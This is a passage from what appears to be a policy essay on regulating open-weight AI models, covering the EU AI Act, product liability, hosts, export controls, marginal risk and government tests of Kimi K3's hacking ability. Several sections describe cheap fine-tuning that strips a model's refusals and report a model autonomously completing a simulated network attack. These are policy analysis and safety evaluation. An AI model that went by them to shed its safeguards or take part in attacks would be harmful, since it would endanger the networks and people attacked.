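Only nine pages argued that the Act, or part of it, didn't apply. One model's publisher wrote that the Act's threshold for general-purpose models was 10²³ FLOP. That figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, and a model below it can still be part of a high-risk system. If even publishers who look up the rules confuse the guidelines with the Act, the guidelines probably aren't reaching most people who fine-tune models.

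Mojica-Hanke and colleagues counted explicit mentions of the Act in English, which doesn't measure compliance, because someone can publish a proper training summary without naming the Act. They couldn't see private pages or those that require users to accept special terms, and some publishers may restrict access because of the Act. They also didn't check systematically for templates, which can make one publisher's habit look like a trend. They contrast the few mentions of the Act with software developers' frequent mentions of data protection law. But most models on Hugging Face are probably too small to count as general-purpose, and nearly all modifiers are below the one-third threshold. These people have little to report, so the low number is partly a result of where the Commission set its thresholds.

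### Product liability

A company with no duties under the AI Act can still have to pay for the damage it causes. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. According to recital 13, software is a product however the supplier delivers it, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

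The Directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Under recital 14, non-profit organisations are normally exempt. Charging for the software brings it back under the Directive. So does using people's personal data, with the same narrow exceptions as in recital 103 of the AI Act.

If a manufacturer then builds the free software into a commercial product, injured people can hold that manufacturer liable under recital 15. Suppose volunteers publish a medical model, and a company builds it into a device that calculates doses. If the model gets a dose wrong and injures a patient, the patient can claim against the company but not, under this Directive, against the volunteers. This division is sensible because the company chose the model, had the chance to test it for this purpose and earns money from the device.

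The company also has to maintain its copy. Recital 31 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act notes that a manufacturer can be strictly liable if a lack of security updates makes its product unsafe. The volunteers may have lost interest in the model years ago, but the company can still retrain it, replace it or switch the feature off in its own devices.

The exclusion is less clear for a large company that, like Meta, gives weights away and expects to profit elsewhere. It is also uncertain whether weights alone are software. The recital excludes information and "mere source code" from the Directive, and it mentions providers of AI systems rather than models. Hacker and Holweg assume that the Directive covers models as well, but a court might decide that it doesn't cover weights alone.

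Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market also counts as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that "substantial" should mean the same here as in the AI Act, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer. If a court combined their argument with the Commission's one-third threshold, the gap in the AI Act would carry over into product liability law. A small company that sold a dangerously fine-tuned model might then escape liability as a modifier, although it could still be liable as the manufacturer of a finished product that contained the model.

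When both the original model and the modification could have caused the harm, Hacker and Holweg propose testing the original against the modified version. If only the modified version produces the harmful output, the modifier should pay. If the original produces it too, its developer should pay, and if both parties contributed, the injured person should be able to claim from either. This test suits open models because anyone who kept the original weights can run the model years later, whereas the developer of a closed model may have retired the version in question.

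The Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and the loss or corruption of their data. It doesn't cover discrimination, defamation or most of the harm done by sexual deepfakes. Victims of those harms have to rely on national law, which varies between countries and usually requires proof that someone breached a duty of care. The Commission proposed a directive to make such claims against AI companies easier, but withdrew it.

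### Hosts

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to somebody else's repository remains its provider. Hugging Face therefore isn't responsible, as a provider, for models that others upload to its site. This is reasonable, since the host didn't make those models and couldn't document their training.

As a host, Hugging Face can reach a large share of modifiers at once, which neither the developer nor the Commission can easily do. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, puts the site's users at more than 18 million, including people at over 200,000 companies. Nvidia has agreed to pay about $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the sale should be complete in the first half of 2027. A host of this size can afford some compliance staff. But it will belong to a company that sells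 the chips on which people run open models, which is a good reason not to leave the rules entirely to the host.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest an automated check based on GitHub's security warnings, which alert programmers when their software relies on a component with a known flaw. Hugging Face could check whether a model probably needs documentation, look for it and ask the publisher to add what is missing. The same tool could prompt modifiers to report whether they have disabled any safeguards, and automatically copy the parent model's licence and test results. None of this requires the host to judge whether a model is dangerous.

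Removing dangerous models is harder. A host can't run serious safety tests on three million models, and a law that made it liable for all of them would encourage it to delete anything doubtful, including models that security researchers need. A better rule would require the host to act once it knows about a specific problem. Hacker and Holweg describe a German precedent from 2013, in which the Federal Court of Justice held that Google didn't have to check every search suggestion in advance, but could be liable for defamatory ones if it failed to act after learning of a violation. The EU's Digital Services Act takes a similar approach to illegal content on hosting services.

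California's AB 853, signed in October 2025, imposes a duty specifically on hosts, meaning platforms that offer the weights or source code of generative AI systems for download. From January 2027, hosts may not knowingly make available a system that fails to put the state's hidden disclosures of AI origin into the images, video or audio it generates. Because the ban applies only to what they know, hosts do not have to test every upload. The duty may still achieve little for open models if the disclosure comes from separate code that users can leave out when they run the model. It should work better against a modifier who openly advertises a version without the disclosures.

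Even a diligent host can remove only its own copies. Action against a few prolific repackagers could make models without safeguards harder to find, but it wouldn't stop someone who already has the file or knows where else to look.

In the summer of 2026, Lawfare reported that the Trump administration was weighing an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. According to Just Security, Chinese models made up 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads over the previous year. Such an order would therefore pressure hosts to remove a huge number of models, most of them presumably harmless, while American models that lack safeguards would stay online. Foreign sites could still distribute the Chinese models.

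### Cloud companies and chokepoints

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but only at chokepoints that many users have to pass through and where somebody can stop them.

Regulators can enforce rules on a closed model through the developer's own service. When the US Commerce Department required a licence in June 2026 for foreigners to use two of Anthropic's models, Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. The order was crude, but it took effect. An earlier American export rule, from January 2025, covered the weights of some closed models but, as Gomes notes, left out weights that developers had released publicly.

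Once the weights are public, the main remaining chokepoints are chips and the cloud companies that rent them out. The American government already restricts exports of advanced chips, and American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes the controls as expanding to remote cloud services. The expansion has been slow so far, and a proposal to make cloud companies report certain foreign customers never took effect. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described growing congressional interest in restricting remote access to advanced computing, just as the government reopened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

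Cloud companies could be good at spotting the modifications that the one-third rule covers. Using 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes millions of dollars and thousands of chips running for weeks, and the company could ask who the customer is and what the training is for. But it has almost no chance of spotting the $9 job that removes a model's refusals, because many ordinary jobs look just like it. Inspecting every customer's training data would be a serious intrusion and would drive away those who use open models for privacy.

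Users can also avoid the cloud by running a model on their own computers, so a cloud rule would mainly affect people who need a very large model or want to run many copies at once. That includes some dangerous users, such as a gang running thousands of automated attacks, but not someone who needs a few answers about a pathogen.

The case for regulating cloud companies is stronger when they offer an open model as a finished service, because they then have the same control over access as the developer of a closed model and can use the same safeguards. Drafters should therefore assign the duties that depend on running a service to whoever runs it, regardless of who trained the model. The original developer would have these duties only for its own service. A cloud company would not have them if it only rented chips to a customer who installed the model without its help.

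### Would the duties fall on volunteers?

One objection is that hobbyists who modify models would have to do much of this work. A student who uploads a model fine-tuned to write poetry has no legal department and, faced with forms and possible fines, will probably stop uploading. The public would then lose many small, useful experiments without becoming any safer.

This is a weak objection to the one-third rule. For the model in the example, crossing the threshold costs $4.6 million in chip time. Even crossing the lower fixed threshold costs about $46,000, an unusual amount to spend on a hobby. The AI Act also defines making a model available on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Some hobbyists may therefore fall outside the definition, though it is unclear how the Commission would treat one who collects donations or uses popular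 models to attract clients.

EU legislators make a similar distinction in other laws. The Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024) doesn't treat supplying open-source software as a commercial activity if its makers don't monetise it, and the Product Liability Directive protects non-commercial developers from strict liability. Legislators could easily justify extending the same protection to hobbyists who modify models. If a company later sells a product built on the student's model, that company can pay for the tests.

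The objection is stronger against a duty that applies regardless of compute, such as declaring that a model's safeguards are gone. But whether a modifier makes money is a bad test for this duty, since people can give away deepfake adapters and models that have no refusals. Complying would also take very little work, because a modifier who deliberately disabled the refusals could tick a box during the upload. Modifiers often already advertise the change in the model's name.

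Repeating safety tests is more work, and a volunteer may not have the computers for it, so the host could automatically run a small standard set of tests once a model passes, say, 10,000 downloads. Hacker and Holweg favour simpler compliance for small companies while leaving their liability in place, and a drafter could be more lenient still with unpaid modifiers. If an unpaid modifier fails to declare a change, the host could send a reminder and then hide the model until the change is declared. The drafter could reserve fines for companies and for people who lie about their changes.

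## Setting the level of danger at which an exemption ends

Safety tests and declarations about missing safeguards do little good when a model couldn't seriously hurt anyone. An exemption for open models can therefore be generous for weak models, but it has to end somewhere below the most dangerous ones. That cutoff is hard to define in terms a developer can apply before uploading the weights.

### Marginal risk

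Marginal risk is the danger that an open release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models, search engines and other tools. If someone can learn to pick a lock from a model, but could learn it equally well from a book in any public library, the model's marginal risk is close to zero.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this idea central to the debate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They proposed six steps for anyone who claims that open models are dangerous: name the threat, estimate the risk that exists without open models, list the defences already in place, give evidence of the risk that open models add, consider how easily people could defend against that added risk, and state the uncertainties. When they checked earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found too little research to say how much open models added to the risk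 of cyberattacks or biological weapons. The criticism was fair, because showing that a model will answer a dangerous question proves little if nobody has checked whether the answer is also on the internet.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, used the concept in a July 2024 report on open-weight models, comparing their risks with those of closed models and other technologies. The agency didn't find enough evidence to justify restricting the weights available at the time, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. That advice was sensible for the models of 2024, but it becomes harder to apply as open models improve.

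### A baseline that moves

Marginal risk depends on the baseline, and every release raises the baseline for the next one. Let B be what an attacker can do with the models already available for download, and M what the attacker can do with a new one. The new model adds

M − B.

Once a developer publishes a model, that model becomes the new baseline for judging the next release. If a regulator objects only when a release adds more than a set amount of danger to the baseline, ten releases can together add up to ten times that amount without any objection.

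Small gains in hacking ability could quickly add up. ExploitBench tests whether models can write attacks on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American closed models averaged 76.2 per cent, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 per cent, and Kimi K3, its successor as the best open model at hacking, scored 32.2 per cent. A regulator might well accept a gain of 7.8 points, but seven gains of that size would take an open model from GLM-5.2's score to above the American average. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 completed 11 of the 32 steps on average, Kimi K3 completed 17, and the leading American models 28.5, so three gains the size of Kimi K3's would be enough.

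The baseline keeps moving. In November 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model. GLM-5.2 was the best open model at hacking by June 2026, and Kimi K3 overtook it in July. Two companies that publish similar models in the same month can even each say that their own model adds nothing beyond the other's.

It also matters whether the baseline includes closed models. Moonshot defended the release of K3.1 Pro in October partly by arguing that better closed models were already public. But criminals can't easily use everything those models can do. When the British and American institutes compared Kimi K3 with American models, they switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. A fair baseline would be what an attacker can get from a closed model with its filters and account bans in place.

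If a law froze the baseline and compared every new model with what was available in January 2025, it would soon stop developers from publishing models no better than ones everybody already has. A drafter could instead use a fixed level of ability to decide which models need testing, and let developers argue about marginal risk when the regulator considers the results. The comparison should cover everything open releases have added over, say, the past two years, so that a developer can't justify a release by comparing it only with a competitor's model from last month.

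### How far open models lag at hacking

In July 2026 AISI published its first analysis of how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. For each open model, AISI looked for the closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates.

The larger part of the study used 70 tasks, each testing a single skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Eighteen need a technical background but little knowledge of security, eight need more than ten years' experience, and the other 44 fall in between. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

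AISI also tested the models on simulated networks, where they had to plan and carry out a whole attack. The main network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers, and attacking it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

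AISI concluded that the lag was 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The lag has probably shortened, but the evidence is fairly weak. The new figure comes from two open models, the ranges overlap, and the 2025 figure comes from internal tests. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking knowledge or because it fails to keep track of a long plan.

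A regulator may worry more about the prices than about the months. A full attempt at a network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. On the narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro $0.28. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, and running a model on other computers may cost more or less.

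The lag itself is also harder to interpret than it looks, because the gap in ability is

speed of progress × lag.

Open models can be fewer months behind closed ones without the gap in capability shrinking. If the best closed models improve by one unit a month and open models are ten months behind, the gap is ten units, and it stays at ten if progress doubles in speed while the lag halves. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, a commentary from July 2026, makes this point about AISI's figures. Its guess was that Kimi K3 was about six months behind overall, and at least four.

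The study covers only hacking, so a regulator can't use it to judge how far open models lag in biology. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), to release the weights by 27 July. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI tested the model between those dates and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

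Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the best American models. On ExploitBench, it never achieved the most serious result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. But Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had done this in earlier tests, and the best of them succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access.

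A regulator who looked only at the average of 17 steps would miss the attempt that succeeded. If every attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which exceeds 90 per cent after 22 attempts. The true chance could be very different, since one success in ten is statistically compatible with anything from less than 1 per cent to more than 40 per cent. Failed attempts against a real company might also set off alarms, which the simulated network doesn't have. Still, any legal threshold based on such a test should specify how many attempts the model gets, because a cheap model can try many times.

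The assessment was preliminary. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They also don't report testing a version fine-tuned for hacking.

That omission could be important. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 is better at general tasks than at hacking because Moonshot trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's models, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of copying from Anthropic's Fable in this way. If The Decoder is right, Kimi K3 may have seen few good examples of hacking, and somebody with the weights could try to train it on more.

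### What the lag gives defenders

The lag gives defenders time. When a closed model becomes good enough to find a certain kind of flaw, software companies with access to it can search their own products before criminals can download a model that is equally good. Let f be the time it takes to find a flaw, r the time to repair it and u the time until users install the update. The defenders finish in time only if

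f + r + u < L,

where L is the lag. For a web browser that updates itself, four months may be plenty. A hospital scanner or a factory controller may go for years without an update, so it will probably still have the flaw when the open model arrives.

Defenders also need access to the closed model. If a company isn't in a trusted-access programme, filters may block its requests, as happened to Hugging Face in July. Such a company may not be able to start preparing until an open model is available, when attackers can start too.

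The next lag between closed and open models may not be as long as the last one. AISI measured some of its largest recorded jumps in hacking ability in two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warns that its results don't predict whether open models will make the same jump. If they do so after a lag of 4 to 7 months, they will reach that level between August and November 2026, but a security team that planned around those dates would be relying on very little evidence.

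A lag of half a year helps defenders much less in biology because, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei has warned, a defence against a weaponised virus takes years. A drafter should therefore end the exemption at a lower level of ability for biology than for hacking, where defenders can repair at least some of the flaws in time.

### The EU's threshold

The EU's exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which depends mainly on whether it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

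A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the European Commission. It has to provide the evidence, such as benchmark results, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the duties end then, but the provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission will consider evidence that a model isn't very capable, but it doesn't accept safeguards as an argument. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data blurs this distinction, because it is a safety measure that also leaves the model less capable, for example in virology. The Commission advises providers to explain how they selected and processed their data, which suggests that it might take filtering into account. But a gap in biology alone would hardly show that a model isn't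 among the most advanced, because the definition covers a model's abilities in general.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This lets it deal with a model that is dangerous despite using relatively little training compute. The provider must then wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. Designation has two weaknesses for open models. First, it will often come after the developer has published the weights, too late for a test to prevent the release. Second, one of the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act is whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and people who download a file from Hugging Face don't normally register with its developer as business users.

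A bigger problem is that the definition compares models with each other. The Commission says the level will change as models improve. Suppose an open model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but the best closed models are far ahead of it by then. Its developer could argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced, even though the virus is just as dangerous. The Commission could still designate the model for its impact, but anyone drafting a new rule would do better to describe the dangerous ability itself.

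### Where compute misleads

The compute threshold takes no account of how well the developer used the computing power. Kimi K2, which Moonshot published in July 2025, has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). The usual formula gives

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

less than a third of the EU's threshold. Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI called the most capable Chinese model four months later, is a further-trained version of it. The further training would have had to use more than twice as much compute as the original run to cross the line. So in November 2025 the leading Chinese open model was probably still below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

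Kimi K3 is a closer case. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives the number of active parameters, 104 billion, but not the number of training tokens. The table shows what different token counts would mean.

| Model | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
| Kimi K3, if trained on as many tokens as K2 | 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 97% |
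| Kimi K3, if trained on 20 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 125% |
| Kimi K3, if trained on 30 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 187% |

Kimi K3 reaches the threshold if it was trained on about 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than K2 used. The formula covers only the main training run, and later training adds to the total. Kimi K3 is therefore probably above the threshold, but an outsider can't be sure. Before the model card appeared, a commenter on the July commentary had estimated that Kimi K3 had 65 billion active parameters. With that many parameters and K2's number of tokens, Kimi K3 would have reached only 60 per cent of the threshold.

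A fixed threshold also becomes more lenient as training methods improve. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's design scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's. If that is right, a model trained with the new methods on just under 10²⁵ FLOP could be as capable as one trained with the old methods on about 2.5 × 10²⁵. Distillation has a similar effect, because a developer that trains on a better model's outputs doesn't need as much compute as went into that model. The Commission can change the threshold by a formal act, but it would have to do so often to keep up.

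Compute is a poor measure of whether a model is dangerous, but it is still useful for deciding which models need tests, because it is known early and is hard to dispute when the developer keeps honest records. The threshold for testing can be fairly low, since testing a harmless model delays the developer only slightly. A regulator should also be able to demand a test of a model below the threshold, for example if an earlier version was unusually good at hacking.

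### China's tiers and draft export rules

Chinese experts have been discussing rules that depend more on what is in the model. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Chen Bing, a professor at Nankai University, proposed three levels of regulation in May 2026 at a meeting held by a court of China's Supreme People's Court. Developers could publish basic models after filing information with a regulator. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would generally not be allowed to publish technology central to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help people make components of biological or chemical weapons.

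None of this is law, but the idea has spread beyond universities. By late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining it to the public. A list like Huang's would describe the danger more directly than a compute threshold does, but officials who took "could be used to find system vulnerabilities" literally could ban almost any good programming model.

The Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licences. The consultation on the draft closed on 15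 November.

Under these rules, foreigners could freely use a Chinese model that stays on its developer's computers, but transferring the model itself might need a licence. The reported American exemption is almost the opposite, since officials may review a closed model but not an open one. The Chinese rules would at least place any check before the transfer, after which a government can no longer control how the model is used.

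The provision for published technology is sensible when it applies to copies, since a licence can't make a public file secret again. The important question for safety is whether the first upload needs a licence. The offer of simplified licences for open-source exports suggests that it sometimes would, but a developer would want to see the final text. It is also unclear how the rules would identify the most important models. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the rules as aimed at top-ranked models. A ranking would have the same fault as the EU's definition, because a model can drop in the rankings without becoming less dangerous.

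China also has reasons other than safety for these controls, including its rivalry with the United States. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that officials will restrict open releases only if they see security risks that they can't reduce and that outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. Officials may also expect a warning from abroad. If American companies are about six months ahead, those companies will probably run into new dangers first, and China would then have time to block its own releases. Webster adds that a model is only part of a threat, because an attacker also needs skill, computing power and a motive. A drafter setting a level of danger should therefore consider whom a model helps, since one that helps only the world's best hackers adds less to the threat than one that lets amateurs hack.

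### Tests, tiers and a trade

Amodei's proposal is the simplest. In the statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he called for compulsory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model reliably does what its developers intend). He approves of industry proposals to exempt less capable models entirely, such as those from start-ups and universities. He thinks the tests should show whether open models are more dangerous than closed ones and whether developers can reduce the danger.

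Amodei also gives a good reason for not banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Legitimate American businesses are unlikely to want to attack a power grid, so the ban would mostly protect American AI companies from competition. But he doesn't define "sufficiently capable", the term a drafter most needs defined. He also accepts that the tests would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because biological weapons threaten it too.

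Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want the degree of openness to depend on how safe the developer can show a model to be. Most models could stay fully open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable for science, verified researchers could apply to download it, as they now apply for access to medical data in the UK Biobank. Others could use it in a sandbox without getting the weights. Government safety institutes would develop the thresholds, because formal international standards take too long.

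Two models from 2025 illustrate the need for common thresholds. Anthropic treated its closed model Opus 4 as potentially dangerous because it might help people with biological and other weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. R1 may still have been less dangerous, since general benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, but without a shared test nobody outside the two companies could easily tell.

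The weak part of the proposal is the restricted download. If 200 institutions have the weights and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent.

A single leak turns a restricted release into an open one. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights on a public forum about a week later. The sandbox is a much better option for a model that is too dangerous to publish. Özcan and colleagues admit that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

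Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a way to encourage open releases rather than restrict them. American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft, distillation and other security threats. The proposal would give them this protection if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, releasing each model only after it passes an independent risk evaluation.

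This trade is clever because the laboratories get something they want and the public gets models that were tested before release, when testing can still make a difference. But the schedule could put pressure on the evaluators, since a failed test would delay a promised model that customers were waiting for. A drafter could reduce that pressure by letting the company keep the safe harbour if it publishes a weaker model instead. The arrangement wouldn't cover companies that don't want the protection, including Chinese developers, so it can't replace a general threshold.

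### Free speech in the United States

An American drafter also has to consider the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require the government's permission to publish something. If weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them would be such a rule. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections in case they are.

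There are reasonable arguments for and against treating model weights as protected speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers who publish weights are also sharing their work with other researchers. But nobody can read a file of weights and understand an idea in it, and most people download one to run it, so a court could reasonably see it as closer to a machine than to an essay.

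Films are clearly speech, and in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court limited how a state could require permission to show them. Censors had to decide quickly, prove that a film was unprotected, and get a prompt decision from a court. A licensing law for weights could copy these rules. The regulator would have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to examine a model, and the developer could publish if the regulator did nothing in that time. To stop the release, the regulator would have to convince a judge that the model had a specific dangerous ability. The regulator should base its decision on what the model helps people do, and never on the opinions the model expresses.

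These protections would be worth having even if weights turned out not to be speech, because they would stop a slow regulator from banning a model by never answering. A duty to test a model and send the government the results would probably be easier to defend than a licence, since the developer could still publish. But it would achieve less if the results were alarming and the developer published anyway.

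### Kimi K3 under three sets of rules

Kimi K3 shows how the existing rules work on a real borderline model. In the EU, the licence matters before the compute does. Willison (2026) quotes a clause that applies to companies that sell access to models as a service. If such a company and its affiliates have revenue of more than $20 million over 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. The Commission's guidelines treat restrictions of this type as disqualifying. Kimi K3 therefore almost certainly isn't exempt, whatever its training compute, and the threshold decides only whether Moonshot also has the safety duties. (Moonshot calls the model "open weight" and doesn't claim that it is open source.)

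| Rule | How it seems to apply to Kimi K3 | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| EU open-source exemption | Fails because of the licence | Whether Moonshot has written the required documents or appointed a representative |
| EU systemic risk | Presumed above about 16 trillion training tokens | The number of tokens, and whether Moonshot notified the Commission |
| US federal review | Voluntary, and Moonshot didn't submit the model | Whether the unpublished framework covers foreign open models at all |
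| California's SB 53 | Almost certainly doesn't apply, because reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 160 trillion tokens | The exact training compute |
| China's draft export rules | Don't apply to the published weights | The final text, and whether a successor's first upload would need a licence |

The July commentary predicts that Moonshot will not comply with EU law in practice and that the EU will do nothing about it for now. That was a guess made before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August, six days after Moonshot uploaded the weights. The Commission could start by asking Moonshot how many tokens it used, which would settle whether the presumption applies.

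The American government has fewer options. It has no export rule for model weights. Cheung and Wang note that it withdrew the January 2025 rule two days before the rule would have taken effect. It can pressure American hosts and cloud companies, but a ban on distributing the file could face a First Amendment challenge. The Chinese government could have stopped the release, and Webster infers that officials didn't consider the risk unacceptable.

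Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service for 11 days before publishing the weights, which gave two government institutes time to test its hacking ability independently. Their results, published four days before the upload, showed that the model could sometimes take over a small company's network. No comparable government test of its biology abilities appeared during those 11 days. A law could require such an interval for any model above the compute threshold, and make it long enough to test biology as well. Moonshot was already selling access to the model before it published the weights, which suggests that a developer can wait a little without losing its customers.
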